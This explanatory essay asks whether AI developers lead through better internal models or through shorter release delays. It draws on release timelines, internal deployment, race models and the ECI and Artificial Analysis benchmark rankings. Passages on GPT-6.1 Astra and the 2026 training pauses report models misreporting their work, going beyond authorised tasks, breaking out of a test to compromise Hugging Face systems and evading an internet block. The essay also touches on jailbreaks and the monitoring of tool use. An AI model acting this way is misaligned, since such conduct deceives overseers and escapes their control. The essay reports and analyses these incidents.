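# Does the Leading AI Developer Have Better Technology, or Does It Release Sooner?

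## What it means for an AI developer to lead

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models, and customers, investors and governments want to know which is ahead. Testers usually compare released models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and the developer whose model scores highest counts as the leader. The public frontier is the highest capability of any released model at a given date.

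Developers also have internal models, which only their own staff and perhaps a few invited outsiders can use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. Her more than two dozen sources were anonymous, and the company replies she printed addressed safety and the pace of releases, not how strong the models are. Still, nobody seriously disputes that internal models exist. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that his company had shown an outside group benchmark scores for unreleased models. Mills also notes that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds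 of mathematical problems.

A developer can top the rankings because its research is better, because it has more computing power, or because it has released its model while a rival is holding back one that could match it. Telling these apart requires knowing what happens between the start of training and public release.

### From training to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text and other data through a network and repeatedly adjusts the network to make it better at predicting what comes next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He considers most of developers' other methods to be ways of harnessing the intelligence that this one simple process yields.

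Those other methods make up post-training. The most important for recent progress is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that if the score fails to capture what the makers wanted, a model can score well without behaving as they wanted. A developer may therefore have a very capable model that it is unwilling to sell.

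Next, the developer's own staff put the model to work. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". This definition doesn't clearly separate deployment from research, since engineers run every model in some sense while they build it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish the two by whether the system is in operation. Nobody relies on a tool yet during development, whereas an internally deployed system performs tasks and generates value inside the company.

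The version of a model that staff use may differ considerably from the one customers get. To prevent misuse, developers add refusals, filters and fallback models to the released version. Kwon and Casper write that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that a company may let an internal system read its private code or launch training runs, which no outside chatbot can do.

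This stage varies in length. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) stresses that some models are later released to the public, while others may stay internal for their whole lifetime. He reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Internal use can also begin before training ends. Pistillo cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks), in which Anthropic reports that staff were already using snapshots of the model during late-stage training.

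A release can also happen in steps. In a limited release, only selected organisations get access, either before a general release or instead of one. Even a broader release may reach different users on different days. According to Exame, OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol available for professional use and integration into other products on 17 November 2026, and began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT on 23 November.

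A model's release delay is the time from its first internal use to its general release. Outsiders often know only when training ended, which is a decent substitute for the date of first internal use, but the two dates can differ, as they did for Opus 4.6.

### Three things that "lead" can mean

When people say that a developer leads, they may mean that it has the best released model. Benchmark rankings are based on this meaning, and it is the right one for someone choosing a product.

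They may instead mean that it has the best internal model. Acharya and Delaney give an example from 2025 in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August but held back for months a model that was stronger at mathematics and had performed at gold-medal level on the most prestigious mathematics competition. Stix and colleagues go further and expect the world's most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, which is close to trivial because a model has to exist before anyone can release it. More substantively, they predict that companies will probably keep a growing number of systems, especially the most capable, for internal use only, and they raise the possibility that some will never be released.

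Finally, a developer can lead in its ability to produce the next model. This depends on researchers, computing power and, increasingly, internal models, which staff use to write code and run experiments. Stix and colleagues argue that this could create a winner-takes-all dynamic. AI researchers do the scarcest and most valuable work in an AI company. A company that can automate part of that work makes its next model sooner, and the next model automates more of it. They add that companies may cut back on external release for competitive gain, which would make rankings of released models least informative when the real gaps were widening.

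That argument was mostly a forecast when it was made in April 2025, but there is now some evidence for its first step. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an eleven-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that most of the acceleration is due to AI. METR studied only Anthropic, so its figure cannot be used to rank developers by their ability to produce the next model. OpenAI has made a more limited disclosure about one product. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the company's "High" threshold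 for AI self-improvement, though an internal model may have met it earlier.

A developer can be behind a competitor on its best internal model but better able to produce the next one. Suppose B's internal models are two months ahead of A's, but A now makes as much progress in one month as B makes in two. A catches up in two months and is ahead afterwards. A ranking of released models on a single day doesn't show this difference in speed.

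### Splitting the public lead

The relation between the best released model and the best internal model is a matter of simple arithmetic. Fix a capability level c, for instance a given score on a given benchmark. Each developer has an internal date for c, when its staff first use a model at that level, and a public date, when it first releases one. By the definition of release delay,

public date = internal date + release delay.

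Subtracting A's public date from B's gives the public lead of A over B, meaning how much earlier A's released models reach c:

public lead of A over B = (internal date of B − internal date of A) + (delay of B − delay of A).

A's technical lead over B is how much earlier A's internal models reach c than B's do. The rest of the public lead is the difference between the two developers' release delays. A positive public lead can come from either part, and the two parts can have opposite signs.

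Release dates can mislead about who leads. Suppose developer A reaches capability level c internally in January and releases in June, while developer B reaches it in March and releases in April. B releases first, even though A reached that level two months earlier.

| | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches c internally | January | March | +2 months (A's technical lead) |
| Release delay | 5 months | 1 month | −4 months |
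| Releases a model at c | June | April | −2 months (A's public lead) |

B's technology is two months behind its competitor's, but B appears to the public to be two months ahead because it waited four months less before release.

If A instead reached c in May and released it one month later, and B's history stayed the same, the public dates would still be June and April, but B would really be two months ahead. Someone who sees only releases cannot distinguish these histories, or any others that fit the same two dates, because the one gap they observe depends on two unknowns, the difference in when the developers reached c and the difference in how long they waited to release it.

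Even rough knowledge of the delays would help in estimating the technical lead. If no developer ever waits longer than six months (Pistillo's figure for GPT-4), their delays can differ by at most six months, so the technical lead must be within six months of the public lead. A developer with a public lead of eight months would then have a technical lead of at least two months, while one with a public lead of two months could be anywhere from four months behind to eight months ahead technically. If some models are never released, the delays have no upper limit, and the public lead no longer guarantees a minimum technical lead.

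A better remedy is to find out the internal dates. Some are now public. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026. But each date covers only one company, and the calculation also needs the date when its rival reached the same capability level. Companies have commercial reasons to keep this information private. Pachocki concedes that publishing OpenAI's internal measurements gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

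The arithmetic is exact, but applying it to real companies involves some judgement:

- The answer depends on c. A developer may release its general-purpose models quickly and hold back one that is exceptional at mathematics, as OpenAI did in 2025, and then its release delay is short for one capability and long for another.
- The first internal model to reach c may never come out. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra and later released GPT-6.2 Astra. If the later model is at least as capable, the public got the earlier one's level of capability through its successor, and the delay for that level runs from the internal use of one model to the release of another.
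- Safeguards may lower what a released model will do on some tasks, so that a release does not bring the whole internal capability to the public.
- Delay at one level can affect the internal date at the next. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, since what a company does with its internal systems shapes what it can release later and when. A developer that holds a model back while its researchers use it may be giving up public lead now for technical lead later.

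Even when a developer is known to have a technical lead, it takes separate evidence to tell whether the lead comes from better research or more computing power.

### Why the answer matters

Forecasters usually extrapolate from released models. If every model waits the same time before release, this causes little error, because the public trend is the internal trend shifted later by a constant. Changes in the delay distort the public trend. Suppose internal capability grows steadily, but the lag between the public frontier and the best internal model lengthens by one month every four months. The public then sees only three months of progress every four months, and a forecaster looking at releases would report a slowdown of a quarter that had not happened inside any company. If the lag shrank, the forecaster would report a spurious acceleration.

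A roughly similar dispute concerns AI progress in 2026. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the case for steady progress was that public models showed one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the data from internal models rule this reading out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Those models strengthen the case for acceleration, but most of the estimated acceleration was present without them, and the increase they added is small compared with METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

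During the delay before release, a company may be using its most capable system with little legal oversight. Kwon and Casper find that the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the United States would apply enforcement only once a developer releases a system externally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do address internal use, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined and provide no independent way to verify what companies report. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all. These gaps matter more as delays grow longer, and regulators who monitor only releases may overlook the company with the most capable system.

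To judge claims about who is winning, a customer only needs to know who has the public lead. An investor, or a government worried about what a company could do with its strongest system, also needs to know about internal models and the ability to produce the next one. In the invented example, both companies could be telling the truth if B announced in April that it had the best model on the market and A replied that its staff had been using one that good since January.

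## Why finished models are released late, early or never

A finished model brings in no revenue until customers can use it, so a developer needs a reason to delay release. It may be unwilling to release a model it has the computers to serve, because it sees risks or because rivals would benefit. Or it may be unable to release the model, because it has too few chips, because running the model costs more than customers would pay, or because a government blocks the release. Release willingness means a developer's readiness to release a model it can serve, so a chip shortage is not evidence of low willingness.

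If a developer delays its best model because it lacks the chips to serve it, a rival with the same model and more chips would release it sooner, and the rival's public lead would come from computing power. Outsiders who attributed the delay to caution would be mistaken.

### Tests, security work and safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which staff train and test a model in sandboxes cut off from outside systems; internal deployment; and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move to the next stage and concedes that its new requirements slow releases.

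OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models first had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its makers intend. OpenAI then restricted their use for an initial period before making them widely available to employees as coding agents. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all internal use that involved tools. The restricted period makes the date of "first internal use" slightly vague, since it could be when that period began or when most employees got access.

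How much work remains after that depends on how dangerous the model turns out to be. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level in a field such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

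OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Company officials described Astra as significantly more capable than Sol, the most advanced OpenAI model on sale at the time, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. A ranking of released models would therefore have understated OpenAI's technology during the delay.

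A developer can shorten this stage by launching with overly broad safeguards and refining them later. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Customers complained about refusals after Anthropic launched its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic responded with updated versions that intervene in 85% fewer medical or biology questions. When a developer releases a model this way, the public gets some of its capabilities only after the safeguards are refined.

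### Serving costs, rivals and governments

Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is held back by caution or by a lack of computing power. Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations on 7 April 2026 but refused to release it generally. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* attributes the decision to the model's ability to find security flaws and write working attacks on them. Less than two weeks earlier, however, drafts of a launch post had leaked. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had written in them that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The company called the documents early drafts, but it had little reason to invent a cost problem in a post meant to advertise the model.

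Cost alone doesn't explain who got access. A company that is short of chips can raise its price or cap usage. Anthropic instead picked organisations that would scan and secure their own code and open-source systems, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Cost could still explain a good part of everyone else's wait, though nobody outside Anthropic can say how much. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Both points make Mythos weaker evidence of caution than the April announcement suggested.

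Safety precautions also take computing power. When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI monitors all of the model's tool use for misaligned behaviour, and it reports in the system card that this has a "significant compute cost". A developer without spare chips may have to choose between weaker monitoring and a later release.

A developer may also delay a release because its chips are more valuable in other uses. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asking about models that could meaningfully contribute to AI research. Ten raised the trade-off between serving customers and running experiments. One argued that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case selling access to the model would be a poor use of that computing.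 Such a delay counts as unwillingness because the developer is able to serve the model, even though the delay is caused by scarce computing.

Fear of helping rivals came up more often, in 12 of the interviews. Competitors can use a released model in their own research or train a cheaper model on its answers (distillation). One interviewee expected companies to keep their largest models private and distil them into the smaller ones they sell. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra and, thezvi notes, strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation.

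Ten interviewees, however, cited financial pressure to release models, and one, a startup founder, pointed out that the companies have to raise billions every year and show growing revenue. Of the 20 participants whose view was clear, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and a fifth expected them to release the models. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to be interviewed may be unusually interested in such scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra is also an early counterexample to the forecast that companies will keep these models internal, since OpenAI released it despite rating it High for AI self-improvement.

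Plans to list on the stock market could speed up or delay a release. A strong launch helps show investors growth, but one that goes badly wrong would worry both investors and regulators. The Decoder, a news outlet, guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic would both time their strongest models to suit their listings, but neither company had said so.

Governments became a cause of delay in 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. The government would approve access "customer by customer", and Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that access was then limited to those the White House had specifically approved. OpenAI's delay was only partly voluntary, since the government had formally made a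 request and Altman presented complying as the fastest route to a wide release. If every developer faces the same review, the delays cancel out when one compares release dates, but a measure aimed at one company changes its position relative to its competitors.

### How long developers have waited

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released one version of the model in June 2024 and another in October, and Amodei didn't make clear which he meant or whether "training" included post-training. His statement implies a delay between training and release of 2 to 5 months for the June version, or 6 to 9 months for the October one.

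Mythos Preview was first used internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that argues against such delays. Anthropic released Fable 5, the first generally available model of the Mythos class, on 9 June. Access then stopped for about 18 days; the same essay mentions export controls that the US government placed on Fable. The earliest firm date for GPT-6 Astra is 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity risk, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November.

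| Model | Start point | Release | Time between | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, 9 to 12 months before January 2025 | June or October 2024, depending on the version | 2 to 9 months | None given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April | 6 weeks | Hacking risk, serving cost |
| Claude Fable 5 | First internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February | General release, 9 June, then about 18 days' suspension | 15 weeks | Safeguards, serving cost; export controls |
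| GPT-5.6 | Start of limited preview, June 2026 | General release planned after the preview | "Couple of weeks" planned | Government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's warning about the model, 7 August | 3 September | At least 27 days | Safeguards, security work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision to shelve it, 28 September | None; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | At least 50 days, if GPT-6.2 Astra is as capable | Failed alignment standards |
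| GPT-6.2 Astra | Internal use, date unknown | 17 November | Unknown | None given |

The start points differ too much to average the second-to-last column or rank the companies by it. The delays for Astra are minimums, because OpenAI's staff must have had the models before the company warned about one and shelved the other. The Fable 5 figure measures how long a class of capability took to reach the public, and Fable 5's own internal date may be much later than February.

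Still, the table gives little evidence that delays got longer in 2026. The fifteen-week delay for the Mythos class is within the range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shorter than the six months that OpenAI held back GPT-4. But the amount of progress made during a delay has probably grown. If capability advances twice as fast, a three-month delay hides as much progress as a six-month delay used to.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pauses

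GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer declining to release a model. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. On 28 September the company said that it had shelved the model after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model misreported what it had and had not done more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

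Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in reducing "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Training a model to persist can also teach it to push past limits. GPT-6.1 Astra improved on laziness but got worse at staying within limits.

Altman called the decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He has a point, because an assistant that lies about its work is a worse product as well as a riskier one. OpenAI's difficulty in training a model that was both persistent and obedient is also a limit of its research, so the decision may not have been pure unwillingness, even though nobody reported a shortage of chips. On this reading, GPT-6.1 Astra was unfinished, and an outsider should hesitate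 before adding its full capability to OpenAI's technical lead. The company's hope of reusing the same base model for further reinforcement learning fits this reading.

The 2026 training pauses differed from shelving a finished model, which delays only its release. Pausing training delays the completion of the next internal model, so the developer loses some of its technical lead.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for later versions of Astra even longer, and restarted the large frontier run on 28 August. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would not require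 one if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

The other pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a block on internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Mint reports that the company then suspended training, evaluations and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place, and that the model in the incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A pause this broad also restricts internal use, so the developer gives up research help from those models during it.

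OpenAI now wants to do more of the checking earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that works, models would reach internal use later but need less time between internal use and release. Anyone who looked only at release delays would then wrongly conclude that the company had become less careful.

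### The pressure to release early

Economists model the pressure to release early as a preemption game, in which each player would rather wait but fears that the other will move first. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this model to two identical AI firms. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi calls it preliminary.

Both firms start developing at time 0, and each picks a time t to release one model. The model's quality q(t) rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the harm it does to society falls as quality rises. Whoever releases first gets a share α of the market, which is more than half, and the other gets 1 − α. If they release together, they split the market equally. Money now is worth more than money later, at discount rate r, so a firm's profit is

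e^(−rt) × value of a model of quality q(t) × market share.

A firm with no competitor would wait until the percentage gain from further improvement falls to r. A firm with a competitor can't safely wait that long, because the other firm could release just before it and take the larger share. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the point where being first with a poor model earns exactly as much as being second with a good one.

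In Qi's numerical example, q(t) = 1 − e^(−t), value equals quality, r is 0.1 and the first firm gets 70% of the market. Time has no particular unit.

| | Release time | Quality at release (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First release under competition | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Single firm without a competitor | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| Best for society | 2.64 | 0.93 |

The single firm ignores the harm but still waits almost as long as society would want. Competition causes about nine-tenths of the rush in this example.

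Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but the paper's own payoffs don't support this. If both released then, each would earn about 0.15. If one firm instead let the other go first and waited until 2.40, both would earn about 0.21. The more natural outcome is therefore one early release and one late one. Two firms with identical technology would then have a large public gap between them, and the apparent leader would be selling the worse model.

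This also weakens Qi's main evidence, which is that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models in November 2025. Qi says the releases came within six days, but the dates in the paper run from 12 to 24 November. The paper predicts simultaneous release, but that prediction doesn't follow from its payoffs. The timing could also have other explanations, such as companies speeding up the release of finished models once a competitor announces one.

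A more serious problem is the game's assumption that a better model is always a safer one. Mythos and Astra worried their makers because they were better, particularly at hacking. For such models, harm rises with capability and falls only with work on safeguards, so a single measure of quality can't represent both capability and safeguards. The game also allows each firm only one release, while real developers release a successor within months, which reduces the value of being first. In the game, a firm gains nothing from an unreleased model, but real developers use internal models to speed up research. The game also leaves out serving capacity and, in its basic form, governments.

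The claim that a developer waits less when it fears being beaten to market still holds. The reverse should also hold, and Qi predicts that a firm with a large jump in capability will delay more. Graham thought in April that competitors were 6 to 18 months from releasing models like Mythos Preview, so Anthropic risked little by waiting. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic had a clear edge with Opus 5.5 and could hold its own next large models until the end of the year. If leaders do tend to wait longer, then the leader's public lead usually understates its technical lead. This is at most a tendency, because a developer can also be slow for lack of chips.

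### What company policies say about competitors

A written commitment could in principle stop the race. In Qi's game, promises to wait work if the other firm can observe them and punish a breach, but otherwise firms ignore them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing training or delaying deployment when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped while competitors carried on. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

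Under that condition, the policy gives Anthropic a reason to wait only when it thinks it is well ahead. A long delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic considers itself ahead, but the evidence is weak. The company held back Mythos Preview for reasons that included cost, and it has not made public its estimate of competitors' internal models or what it means by "significant".

The requirements in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depend on a model's capability level, and they did delay Astra. But OpenAI can change the framework, and it told Axios in August, while parts of Astra's development were on hold, that it was doing so. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) approves of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to a private company making it. A voluntary policy lasts only as long as the company finds it worth keeping, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay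 spotlights AI scaling risks* lists financial ambition as the obvious thing that might override it.

### Whether delay makes anyone safer

*Beware delaying public deployment* disputes the assumption, common in this discussion, that waiting reduces risk, when the delay affects only the public. It argues that an internal model with bad goals can pass those goals on if it is used to build its successor, and that a safety check just before public release comes too late to help. Meanwhile, the public, outside researchers and most of government see only older models and have less chance to understand what is coming, while a few people inside one company have sole use of the best system. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

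According to the essay, the biggest drawback of releasing a model is plausibly that competitors can use it to speed up their own AI research. Delay probably also reduces misuse in the short run. The essay still argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training, because the danger of a global catastrophe was low enough.

Supporters of staged release argue that it can reduce harm from misuse. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between an attacker and a defender who both get their capability from the same AI model. The defender's safety depends on its lead over the attacker, so releasing the model to both at once may leave the defender no better off. Releasing it to the defender first creates a protective lead, which the developer weighs against the disadvantages of waiting. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to organisations that would repair their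 own software closely follows this logic.

The two arguments concern different dangers, and both could be right. A head start for defenders helps against hackers but does little about a company whose internal models are building their successors out of public view. *Beware delaying public deployment* also doubts that access for a few selected partners provides most of the benefits of full release. The practical question is whether the developer slows down internally while the public waits. In August OpenAI did so for certain training runs. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. Jain said that models shipped to users face "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", and ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

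## How released models are ranked

A model enters the public rankings only when outsiders can test it, so a ranking can at best show who leads among publicly available models. Even that is hard to establish because models are good at different things and testers run them in different ways. Two careful testers can therefore name different leaders in the same week.

A single benchmark also stops being useful for ranking the leading models once they all score close to 100%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Testers move on from such benchmarks to harder ones that older models may never have taken. The main rankings therefore combine many benchmarks.

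### One scale from many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. If enough students took both an easy exam and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second was, and testers can place all the students on one scale.

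In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is a logistic function of the difference between C and D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

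| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Solving the formula for C gives the capability implied by a score s: C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α. A score of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI both imply an ECI of about 150, though the ARC-AGI score would count for 13 points more in a plain average.

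Real results never agree this neatly, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. This gives a range of plausible values for each, and Epoch publishes the mean and a 90% interval for every model's capability. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it.

Scores near 0% or 100% are poor measures of capability. With ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 ECI points, while going from 95% to 96% corresponds to more than one, so a few lucky answers near the top would change the estimate a lot. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch fixes the scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only differences between models are meaningful.

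The ECI's main weakness is that it assumes one number can describe a model. Epoch AI concedes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, and that some of the scores come from developers, who may have picked the flattering ones. To counter this selection, Epoch adds its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the outcome. It has no equally good remedy for developers who train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download, so their lag behind closed models may be longer than the four-month average Epoch gives for 2026.

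Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google's models are among those ranked. But Epoch owns the index and has published the code, so a rival that suspected bias could check the code for it.

### How long a model stays on top

GPT-4 had the highest ECI of any released model for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts Claude 3 Opus as the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026. Half of them led for about seven weeks or less.

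| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the series as a sign of much fiercer competition. Competition probably explains part of the increase in leader changes, but the number would rise even without closer rivals. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader, so companies that release more often will produce more changes.

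A developer's new model can also overtake its own earlier one. o1-mini and o1 are both OpenAI models, and together they led for 194 days. By the dates and scores in Epoch's tables, OpenAI led again from 16 April to 18 November 2025 with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. That lead lasted seven months, though none of the four models led for more than nine weeks. The time a company spends in the lead is therefore a better measure for judging developers than the time each model does.

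Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals about 26 days of progress. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a lead of under four weeks. In the table behind Epoch's count of leaders, however, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models and benchmarks, so models this close can swap places between editions.

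The 90% intervals in that table run from 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from 158.2 to 169.2 for Fable 5. Each interval is wider than the gain from nine months of progress. The intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model is better, because an error in estimating a benchmark's difficulty can shift both models' scores in the same direction. Even so, a lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

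Epoch says that recalculation rarely changes the ranking significantly. But models with close scores do swap places. The June table lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.6, just behind GPT-5 Pro at 150.5. The mid-November version of Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, from a year after the models came out, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 152 and GPT-5 Pro at 151.

### Weighted averages and votes

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks them more simply, by running every model through the same tests and averaging the results with fixed weights. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. A test of questions about long documents counts for 5% of the total, and AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, counts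 for 15%.

An average is easier to check than a statistical model, and because one organisation runs all the tests, developers can't choose which results to submit. But someone has to choose the weights, and more than one choice can be reasonable. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra scores 12 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing tasks, and 7.8 points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. In an index of just those two tests, Astra would lead if they were weighted equally, and Fable 5.1 would lead if the exam counted for more than about 61% of the score.

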